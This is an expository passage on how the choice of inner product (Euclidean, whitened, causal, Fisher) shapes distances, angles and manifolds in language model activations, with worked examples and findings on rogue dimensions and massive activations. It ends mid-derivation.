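# Choosing the inner product for representation geometry: Euclidean, whitened and causal metrics

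## What an inner product does to a set of activations

An inner product defines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Interpretability researchers rely on one whenever they report that two of a language model's activations are close together, or that the months of the year form a ring. Most use the Euclidean inner product without comment. There are infinitely many others, and they give different distances and angles for the same vectors, and sometimes a different nearest neighbour.

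### From a context to token probabilities

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, which compute in layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes this computation as a running sum. The model looks up a vector for each token of the context, and every layer adds to it. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks transform what has accumulated at the same position. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation, written h. It is a list of d numbers, where d ranges from several hundred to many thousands.

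After the last layer the model normalises the activation, which brings it to a standard scale, and obtains the vector λ. The model also stores one vector of the same length for each token y in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ_y. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product λᵀγ_y: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

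P(y | λ) = exp(λᵀγ_y) / Σ_y′ exp(λᵀγ_y′)

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent form exp(λᵀγ_y − A(λ)), where A(λ) is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. A(λ) cancels when we compare two tokens, so the logarithm of their probability ratio is λᵀ(γ_y − γ_y′). If the logit of "July" exceeds the logit of "June" by 2, the model gives "July" about 7.4 times the probability of "June". The probabilities depend only on differences between unembedding vectors, so adding the same vector to all of them changes no probability.

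The output step pairs an activation with an unembedding vector through the product λᵀγ_y but never compares two activations, so the researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between λ and λ′. Next-token training does not determine this distance either, because an invertible linear change of activation coordinates, compensated elsewhere in the model, leaves every probability unchanged. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that theory built on the softmax formula covers only the last layer, since at any earlier layer the rest of the network processes h before the output.

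### Feature manifolds

As one feature of the text changes, such as the month or year it mentions, the activations tend to trace a low-dimensional curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold.

The best-known example is the ring of months, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They studied GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions, kept only the part of each activation that one group could reconstruct, and plotted the result with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The twelve months appear in order around a circle, with December next to January and January opposite July. Interventions on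 Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use such circles to calculate which month comes a given number of months after another.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the ring to the training text. How often two months occur near each other depends almost entirely on the interval between them, and the paper derives a closed loop from that symmetry in simple word-embedding models.

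Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the Mistral 7B months in three dimensions instead of two and found that the curve also weaves through the third, which the flat plot hides. For the days of the week, researchers typically average the activations for each day and draw a smooth curve through the seven averages, so the arcs between the days are interpolated rather than observed. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that curve mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and found behaviour closer to seven separate states. None of the natural text that they tried produced activations in the gaps.

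Gupta and colleagues also measured the angles between neighbouring days and found values from about 44° to 60°, whereas on an evenly spaced ring every angle would be 51.4°. Measuring an angle requires an inner product. So does finding the plane in which they measured the angles, because PCA needs a definition of length to find the direction of greatest variation. Distances on a manifold also depend on the inner product. The chord distance between two points is the length of the straight line that joins them, and the path distance is the length of the shortest route that stays on the manifold. The inner product affects path distance too, because the length of a path is the limit of the summed lengths of many short chords.

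### Lengths and angles from a matrix

An inner product takes two vectors u and v and returns a number. It must be linear in each vector and give the same result in either order, and the product of a non-zero vector with itself must be positive. Every rule that meets these conditions has the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀQv

where Q is a symmetric positive definite matrix with d rows and d columns. The diagonal entries of Q set how heavily each coordinate counts, and the off-diagonal entries determine how far a step along one coordinate also counts as a step along another. With the identity matrix, Q = I, the formula reduces to the ordinary dot product. The room for choice is large: a symmetric matrix for activations with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million free numbers.

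Once Q is in place, the usual geometric quantities follow:

- The length of u is √(uᵀQu).
- The distance between activations h and h′ is the length of their difference, so the squared distance is (h − h′)ᵀQ(h − h′).
- The cosine similarity of u and v is uᵀQv divided by the product of their lengths. It is the cosine of the angle between them, and the two are orthogonal when uᵀQv = 0.
- The projection of u onto the direction of v is the vector (vᵀQu / vᵀQv) v. What remains of u after subtracting it is orthogonal to v under the same Q.

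There is a second way to see all this, which is often easier to work with. Any positive definite Q factors as Q = WᵀW for some invertible matrix W, and then

uᵀQv = uᵀWᵀWv = (Wu)ᵀ(Wv).

Measuring with Q therefore gives the same numbers as applying the linear map W to every vector and then measuring with the Euclidean inner product. *Distance Metric Learning for Kernel Machines* (2012) states this equivalence for distances in general, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) applies it to the hidden layers of neural networks. To run PCA or a nearest-neighbour search under Q, a researcher can transform the activations by W and use standard software. More than one W gives the same Q, because applying a rotation after W changes no lengths or angles.

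The map W stretches space in some directions and shrinks it in others, so a sphere becomes an ellipsoid. Straight lines stay straight, parallel lines stay parallel, and the midpoint of two activations remains their midpoint. If a flat boundary separates two groups of activations before the map, a flat boundary also separates them afterwards, so whether a linear probe (a linear classifier that predicts a concept from the activations) exists does not depend on Q. A closed loop stays closed, although a circle generally becomes an ellipse.

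Changing the inner product generally changes distances and angles, but the change in relative distances is bounded. Let q_max and q_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q, which are the factors by which it scales squared lengths in its most and least stretched directions. Moving from the Euclidean product to Q changes the ratio of two distances by at most a factor of √(q_max / q_min). A Q with nearly equal eigenvalues therefore has little effect on relative distances, while one whose eigenvalues span several orders of magnitude can change almost all of an activation's nearest neighbours.

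When Q has a zero eigenvalue, it is only positive semidefinite and does not strictly define an inner product, so some distinct activations have distance zero. This matters for metrics built from a model's outputs, since a change in activation may have no effect on the output.

Writers on metric learning, the branch of machine learning that fits Q to data, call every distance of this form a Mahalanobis distance, as *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) does. Statisticians usually use the name only when Q is the inverse of a covariance matrix.

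### Three points under two inner products

Under the Euclidean product, the activations A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (0, 3) form a right angle at A. Under the inner product whose matrix Q has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), a vector (a, b) has squared length 4a² + 2ab + b². The vector from A to B then has squared length 16, the vector from A to C has squared length 9, and their inner product is 6. The cosine of the angle at A is 6 / (4 × 3) = 0.5, so the angle is 60°.

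| | Euclidean, Q = I | Q with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A to B | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from A to C | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from B to C | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Nearest neighbour of A | B | C |
| Nearest neighbour of B | A | C |
| Angle at A | 90° | 60° |
| Projection of C onto the direction of B | (0, 0) | (0.75, 0) |

Changing the inner product changes the nearest neighbour of A from B to C and makes the right angle at A acute. It also changes the projection of C onto B. Under the Euclidean product this projection is zero, so a researcher might conclude that the two directions represent unrelated things. Under the other product it is three eighths of B.

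The equivalent linear map W has rows (2, 0.5) and (0, 0.866). It leaves A in place and moves B to (4, 0) and C to (1.5, 2.6). Measuring the moved points with an ordinary ruler and protractor gives the right-hand column of the table. The eigenvalues of Q are about 4.30 and 0.70, so no ratio of distances can change by more than a factor of 2.5. The ratio of AB to AC doubles, from 2/3 to 4/3.

Trained networks show the same effect. Cain took a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, applied an invertible linear map to its hidden layer and adjusted the final classifier to compensate, so that every prediction stayed the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Each activation's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the map had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of either list) of 0.72, which corresponds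 to a little over eight shared neighbours. In an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the cosines changed less, by 0.05, but the neighbour lists changed by almost the same amount. These are small vision networks and Cain chose the maps, so we can't infer from these figures how much a realistic choice of Q would alter the geometry of a language model.

### The candidates

Work on language models mostly uses four kinds of inner product. The raw Euclidean product sets Q = I and uses the model's coordinates unchanged. Whitening by the activation covariance sets Q to the inverse of that covariance, so a difference counts for more in directions where activations vary little. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) introduces the causal inner product, which applies to differences between unembedding vectors.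 It makes two concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently in the output, such as English versus French and male versus female. Metrics based on output sensitivity let Q differ from point to point. The main one, the Fisher metric, measures a small change in activation by how much it changes the token probabilities.

Most newer proposals belong to one of these families. For example, in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare the directions in a dictionary using an inner product induced by the activations, arguing that the Euclidean inner product does not fully capture the relevant geometry.

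The candidate inner products can disagree even in the three-point example. Suppose A, B and C are last-layer activations in a model with only two tokens, whose unembedding vectors differ by (0, 1). The model gives each token a probability of one half at A and B, and gives one of them about 95 per cent at C. The step from A to B has length 0 if measured by its effect on the output, 2 under the Euclidean product and 4 under the second product in the table. All three lengths are correct, because each measures something different.

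Park, Choe and Veitch wrote that it was unclear which inner product is appropriate for understanding a model's representations, and Modell and colleagues treated the meaning of distance in representation space as an open question. The problem is to determine which Q makes the distances and angles researchers recover meaningful, and what they mean under that Q.

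## Why next-token training leaves the inner product open

Next-token training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. Activations and unembedding vectors affect the training objective only through these probabilities, so two sets of vectors that give the same probabilities for every context score equally well. In their 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues showed that such sets always exist and that the Euclidean angles between vectors generally differ from one set to another.

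### The change of coordinates

Take any invertible matrix A with d rows and d columns, and any vector β with d entries. Replace every unembedding vector γ_y by Aγ_y + β, and every last-layer activation λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logit of token y is

(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ_y + β) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ_y + λᵀA⁻¹β = λᵀγ_y + λᵀA⁻¹β

The first term is the old logit. The second is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and the probabilities don't change.

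But the Euclidean product of two activations changes from λᵀλ′ to λᵀA⁻¹A⁻ᵀλ′. The two products agree for all pairs only if A is orthogonal, that is, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

A toy model with two dimensions and four tokens shows the effect. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), let β = (1, 2), and let two contexts have activations λ₁ = (1, 0) and λ₂ = (0, 1). The change of coordinates moves these activations to (1, −1) and (0, 1).

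| Token | γ | Aγ + β | Old logits at λ₁, λ₂ | New logits at λ₁, λ₂ | Probabilities at λ₁, λ₂ (old and new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.37, 0.13 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 0, 1 | −1, 3 | 0.13, 0.37 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 0.37, 0.37 |

All logits at λ₁ fall by 1 and all logits at λ₂ rise by 2, so no probability changes. The angle between the two activations grows from 90° to 135°, and the distance between them grows from 1.41 to 2.24. Among the unembedding vectors, the angle between the step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "king" to "roi" shrinks from 90° to 45°, so gender and language no longer look independent.

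This freedom is large in high dimensions, because a suitable A can send any d linearly independent activations to any other d linearly independent vectors. The average activations for the twelve months, in a space of several thousand dimensions, are almost certainly linearly independent, so some A gives them equal lengths and puts every pair at right angles. December is then as far from January as from July, and PCA on the averages does not single out the plane of the ring.

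If two models of the same dimension d give identical next-token probabilities, then under two mild conditions their last layers can differ only by an invertible linear map. The activations must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between unembedding vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) starts from this earlier result. If either condition fails, only the parts of the vectors that contribute to the logits have to be related by an invertible linear map, and the remaining parts can differ non-linearly.

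The paper then proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same probabilities or in none. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps parallel steps parallel, but it may not preserve right angles.

### Which matrices give the same distances after the change

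A researcher who wants distances that do not depend on this arbitrary choice needs a matrix Q that changes along with the coordinates. Call the matrix for the new coordinates Q̃. The squared distance between two new activations is

(A⁻ᵀλ − A⁻ᵀλ′)ᵀ Q̃ (A⁻ᵀλ − A⁻ᵀλ′) = (λ − λ′)ᵀ A⁻¹Q̃A⁻ᵀ (λ − λ′)

This equals the old squared distance for every pair if and only if A⁻¹Q̃A⁻ᵀ = Q, which gives Q̃ = AQAᵀ. We can test a candidate matrix by computing it from the old vectors and again from the new ones, then checking whether the two results satisfy this equation.

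| Matrix on activation space | The same matrix after the change | Follows the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, I | I | Only if A is orthogonal |
| Inverse activation covariance, Σ⁻¹ | (A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹)⁻¹ = AΣ⁻¹Aᵀ | Yes |
| Unembedding covariance, Cov(γ) | A Cov(γ) Aᵀ | Yes |
| Fisher matrix, F(λ) | A F(λ) Aᵀ | Yes |

The third row has the unembedding covariance instead of its inverse because the usual causal inner product applies the inverse to unembedding differences, and the corresponding matrix for activations is the covariance itself. The Fisher matrix at λ is also a covariance of unembedding vectors, but it weights each token by the probability the model gives it at λ. The change of coordinates doesn't alter these probabilities, so the weights stay the same. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) uses the Fisher metric to measure how sensitive a prediction is to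 the model's final activation.

In the toy model, with each token counted once, Cov(γ) is one quarter of the identity. Under the inner product it defines, λ₁ and λ₂ are orthogonal and their squared distance is 0.5. After the change, λ₁ and λ₂ become (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the covariance has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Under the new covariance, the two vectors are still orthogonal and their squared distance is still 0.5.

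A metric must pass the test for distances to depend only on the model's predictions, but many metrics pass. The inverse activation covariance passes whether the researcher computes it on encyclopedia articles or on program code, and these give different matrices. The unembedding covariance passes whether tokens are weighted equally or by frequency. The sum of two matrices that pass also passes, so the candidates can be mixed in any proportion. Also requiring causally separable concepts to be orthogonal still leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for fixing them.

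Cain describes whitening as a convention for choosing the inner product, which uses the coordinates in which the activation covariance is the identity. A researcher could equally use the coordinates in which the unembedding covariance is the identity, and would get different angles.

Only the rule "always use the identity" fails the test. A researcher could use I in the coordinates that training produced and AAᵀ in any rewritten version, and the distances would agree. But someone who received only the rewritten model would not know A, so a defence of the Euclidean product has to explain why the coordinates that training produced are special.

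### The same problem in recommender systems

Recommender systems based on matrix factorisation have the same structure as the softmax layer. They learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Engineers then often compare two items by the cosine similarity of their vectors, although training never used it.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines what cosines between embeddings mean. The model's predictions stay the same if each coordinate of the user vectors is multiplied by a non-zero number and the same coordinate of the item vectors is divided by that number. These multipliers form a diagonal matrix D. Whether training determines D depends on the regularisation, the penalty that discourages large weights. The paper solves two common cases exactly.

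If the penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, D is arbitrary. In the full-rank case, one choice of D makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. Another choice gives the same predictions but quite different similarities. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately, the solution is unique up to a rotation, which doesn't change the cosines. Even then, Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of semantic similarity.

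They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, so that they could compare results with the correct similarities. Under the first penalty, three reasonable choices of D gave very different similarities between items. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where each layer may have its own regularisation and hence its own implicit scaling.

Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) accepts the result but blames the training objective. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling by D would break that constraint, so the freedom to rescale disappears. The proof needs item vectors that point in enough different directions, because a rescaling can preserve the lengths of a few particular vectors. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, since the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions.

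### Normalisation layers allow only rotations

Transformers do normalise their activations during training, and this is the main objection to applying the argument of Park and colleagues to a whole network. In many current models, each block reads the running sum h through a step called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the Euclidean length of h. The model then multiplies each coordinate of the result by a learned number, the gain.

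Suppose we replace h by Bh throughout the network, for some invertible matrix B. The weight matrices that write into the running sum can include B, and those that read from it can include B⁻¹. But the normalisation between them now divides by ‖Bh‖ instead of ‖h‖, so the network computes the same function in this way only if ‖Bh‖ is a fixed multiple of ‖h‖ for every h. B must then be a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform scaling, which the normalisation removes.

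Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the output of an RMSNorm transformer stays exactly the same when any orthogonal matrix is used to rotate the input embeddings, the unembedding matrix and all the matrices that read from or write to the running sum. They used this for compression, rotating activations onto their principal components and deleting the minor ones. LLaMA-2 70B kept 99 per cent of its zero-shot task performance after losing up to a quarter of its parameters. *ARO* (2026) emphasises that the rotation must be the same in every layer, because all layers share one running sum.

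Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this step singles out the direction of the vector whose entries are all equal, so LayerNorm does not commute with an arbitrary rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction and the gains into neighbouring weight matrices, which gives an equivalent RMSNorm model. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same conversion.

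The gains restrict the choice of coordinates further if they stay separate from the weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that the only orthogonal changes then available are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, provided that no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation layer. This condition held in all five public checkpoints that Sweeney examined. Moving the gains into the adjacent weights allows all rotations again. The distinction matters for claims about individual coordinates, but not for Euclidean distances and angles, which all of these changes preserve.

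So the objection holds for the running sum, because Euclidean geometry is the same in every version of the model that these rewritings can produce. The theorems cover coordinate changes that pass through the normalisation, but Sweeney points out that they do not describe every network with the same input–output behaviour.

### The last layer has more freedom

Park and colleagues' argument concerns λ, and only linear steps remain between the final normalisation and the softmax, so a general matrix can act there. *DOTResize* (2025), another compression method, handles a general invertible matrix by splitting it into a rotation, which passes through RMSNorm, and a remainder, which it moves into the weights that follow.

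Write x for the final activation after RMSNorm but before the gains, and G for the diagonal matrix of gains, so that λ = Gx. Move the earlier gains into the weights, rotate the whole running sum by R, choose new positive final gains G′, and replace each unembedding vector γ_y by G′⁻¹RGγ_y. The new last-layer activation is G′Rx, and the logits are the same as before. Its squared Euclidean length is

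xᵀRᵀG′²Rx

Every symmetric positive definite matrix has the form RᵀG′²R for some orthogonal R and some positive diagonal G′. We can therefore give λ any inner product we like without changing the architecture. The construction requires separate matrices for input embeddings and unembeddings. If a model uses one matrix for both, the compensation at the output would generally change the input embeddings too.

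The vector x always lies on a sphere. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) show that the gains and the unembedding matrix stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, on which all the model's logits lie. They reconstructed the ellipsoid from the outputs of a model with one million parameters and 64-dimensional activations. The calculation is infeasible for production-scale models with current methods.

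This lets us define the Euclidean product on x without referring to coordinates. If the activations point in enough different directions, it is the only inner product, up to overall scale, that gives them all the same length. On λ, its matrix is G⁻², which follows the rule Q → AQAᵀ if we recompute it from that definition. Euclidean distance at the last layer is therefore well defined before the gains are applied, but afterward it depends on how scale is divided between the gains and the unembedding vectors, which is arbitrary.

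### Weight decay and the optimiser

The training procedure also distinguishes between versions of a model that give the same probabilities, because weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) shows that a rotation leaves this sum unchanged. A stretch generally changes it, so weight decay favours some coordinates over others, much as the second penalty does in the analysis by Steck and colleagues. But their penalty acts directly on both sets of vectors being compared, whereas weight decay in a transformer acts on weights and affects activations only indirectly.

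If we rotate a problem and its starting point, plain gradient descent gives the rotated version of the original result. Adam, a widely used optimiser, does not have this property because it adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) compared AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with a form of gradient descent on a small 24-dimensional problem. After 15 steps, rotating the problem had changed AdamW's result, beyond the rotation itself, by as much as 1.8 in a single entry, which is comparable in size to the weights. For gradient descent, the original and rotated runs matched to within rounding error once the rotation was accounted for.

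*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam fitted by about one third, but made no systematic difference to recovery over twelve test cases. Adam's dependence on the axes may help explain why individual coordinates sometimes look meaningful. It is not a reason to favour one inner product over another, because rotating the axes leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. A more direct argument for the Euclidean product would be that gradient descent itself tends to place unrelated concepts at Euclidean right angles.

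### What the Euclidean product regains

If rotations are the only permitted changes of basis, the rule becomes Q → RQRᵀ, and the identity satisfies it because RIRᵀ = I. The inverse activation covariance, the unembedding covariance and the Fisher matrix also satisfy it, since they transform correctly under every invertible matrix. Normalisation therefore allows the Euclidean product on the running sum but doesn't rule out any of the alternatives.

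Next-token training also gives no reason to think that Euclidean distance reflects what the model uses. RMSNorm computes the length of each activation, not the distance between two activations. Just before the final normalisation, h and 2h lead to practically the same prediction, although the distance between them equals the length of h. In a LayerNorm model, adding the same number to every coordinate of h has no effect on any later block, but it counts in full towards the Euclidean distance. Each block also multiplies the normalised activation by its own weight matrix W. A difference u becomes Wu, with squared length uᵀWᵀWu, so the same difference can be large for one block and negligible for the next.

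## Raw Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

With Q = I, every coordinate has the same weight, so those that vary most contribute most to the distance between activations. For two activations drawn independently from the same distribution, the average squared distance is

E‖h − h′‖² = 2(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²)

where σ_i² is the variance of coordinate i. A coordinate with 40 per cent of the total variance supplies 40 per cent of the average squared distance, even if there are thousands of others.

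Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two activations but depends on the position of the origin. Adding the same vector to every activation changes the cosines but not the Euclidean distances. A single coordinate can therefore dominate cosine similarity through a large mean or a large variance, but it can dominate Euclidean distance only through a large variance.

### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity. The cosine of u and v is a sum in which coordinate i contributes u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖). They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four transformers with 768 coordinates each and two older word-embedding models with 300. If all coordinates in a transformer contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 per cent of the average cosine.

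| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

The dominant coordinates are called rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate has an average value of 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If a token has the value 180 in that coordinate, the coordinate adds 32,400 to the squared length of the token's activation, while the other 767 together add only about 460.

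| The other 767 coordinates | Cosine with all coordinates | Cosine without the large one |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.000 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 0.986 | about 0 |
| Exactly opposite | 0.972 | −1 |

The other 767 coordinates can change the cosine by at most 0.03. The large coordinate doesn't affect the Euclidean distance between these two tokens, because the two values of 180 cancel. But if one token had 180 and the other 150, the difference would add 900 to the squared distance, about as much as all the other coordinates together add for two unrelated tokens.

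Rogue dimensions also change which pairs count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the dimensions that contributed most and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. After one deletion in XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82 per cent after one deletion and 23 per cent after three. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

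The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, called rogue dimensions, mattered much less to the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the output probabilities. The mismatch between their influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a similarity score based on them largely reflects punctuation and position.

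Standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, was the remedy that worked best. It brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

Standardisation moves the origin and sets Q to the diagonal matrix with entries 1/σ_i². This matrix depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating the activations and standardising again generally changes the distances, even though the raw Euclidean distances stay the same.

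### Massive activations

Research on larger language models has focused on extremely large individual entries. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) defines a massive activation as an entry with an absolute value above 100. These entries occur in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. They can be 10,000 or more times as large as the median entry.

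According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), massive activations arise at one layer and persist because later layers add to the same running sum. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block.

The largest values vary greatly in size between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximums of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model. In layers with very large values, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance. Models without such values needed hundreds of components to account for that much.

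Even a few such tokens can dominate a sample. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 8,000 in some coordinate and the rest have 0. That coordinate then has a variance of about 634,000. If each of 1,535 other coordinates has variance 1, this one accounts for 99.8 per cent of the total, and the first principal component mostly separates the unusual tokens from the rest. A researcher studying months or years can avoid this by leaving those tokens out, without changing the inner product.

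Massive activations are useful to the model. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, set the six largest activations in Pythia 160M to zero, and accuracy fell from 41 to 21 per cent. Zeroing six random ones made almost no difference. They also cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average over many inputs had a negligible effect. Together, these results suggest that the model depends on a large value in that place but makes little use of how it varies between texts. Such a value raises the cosine between activations but carries little information about their content.

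This seems to conflict with the weak effect of rogue dimensions on GPT-2 and XLNet, but the experiments differ. Timkey and van Schijndel edited the last few layers, and they removed a coordinate after the normalisation step had already divided by a length that included it, so the coordinate still affected the overall scale.

### Cosine similarity in current models

Unrelated activations still have very high cosines in recent models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studies 21 base models using the same sentences in ten languages. It reports the average cosine over 5,000 random pairs and the number of principal components needed to cover 98 per cent of the variance. The table gives the results at the layer where one measure of sharing between languages peaks.

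| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but the variance is spread over thousands of directions in OPT and concentrated in two in Qwen3. A large shared mean is enough to produce a high average cosine. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also reports IsoScore, which uses the covariance matrix to measure how evenly variance is spread. Researchers use "anisotropy" for both a high average cosine and unevenly spread variance, although the two affect distances differently.

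Concentrated variance is a serious problem for PCA. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the language of a text, using either the leading components or the remaining ones. In the affected layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B, accuracy was at chance with the leading components and 96 to 99 per cent with the rest. A two-dimensional Euclidean PCA plot of those layers would therefore capture 98 per cent of the variance but almost no information about language.

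Nearest neighbours were more reliable. One of the four measures compared uses each token's five nearest neighbours by raw cosine similarity in the full space. Across the 21 models, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well training on English tasks transferred to other languages, and it was the only measure whose association with transfer remained significant within model families. Subtracting the mean activation first changed its values by only 0.003 on average. A shared mean pushes all cosines towards 1 but can leave their order nearly intact, as in the XLNet example. The correlation is across whole models, so it does not validate individual distances.

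Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested more directly whether cosine similarity matches meaning, applying 19 similarity measures to 19 models that turn sentences into vectors and comparing the scores with labels in seven datasets. The largest coordinate accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in GPT-2, 15 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 per cent in Mistral-7B.

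In the ten models where this share was below 1 per cent, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by 0.001. In the other nine, it improved on cosine's correlation of 0.324 by 0.055. The best alternatives compared the rank order of coordinates or summed the absolute differences between them, which limited the influence of any single very large coordinate. Euclidean distance did no better than cosine.

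Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal directions from the nine models with concentrated variance. Cosine's correlation rose to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10 per cent. In the ten models with well-spread variance, removing the leading directions slightly reduced cosine's correlation, so those directions held useful information.

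These results support using cosine similarity where variance is well spread. Most of the models with well-spread variance were trained to make cosine similarity meaningful, unlike the base language models that interpretability researchers usually study.

### Does gradient descent favour Euclidean right angles?

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason why the Euclidean product might suit language models. They assume that text reflects a set of hidden binary concepts, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. Each token corresponds to one combination of values for all the concepts. A context fixes some values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. They use a graph to describe which concepts depend on each other, and count two concepts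 as unrelated when the graph separates them.

Take two tokens that differ only in gender, with unembedding vectors γ₁ and γ₀, and a context with last-layer activation λ. Let λ′ be the activation for a context that also fixes an unrelated concept, such as language. This extra information does not change the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so their logit difference λᵀ(γ₁ − γ₀) stays the same:

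(λ′ − λ)ᵀ(γ₁ − γ₀) = 0

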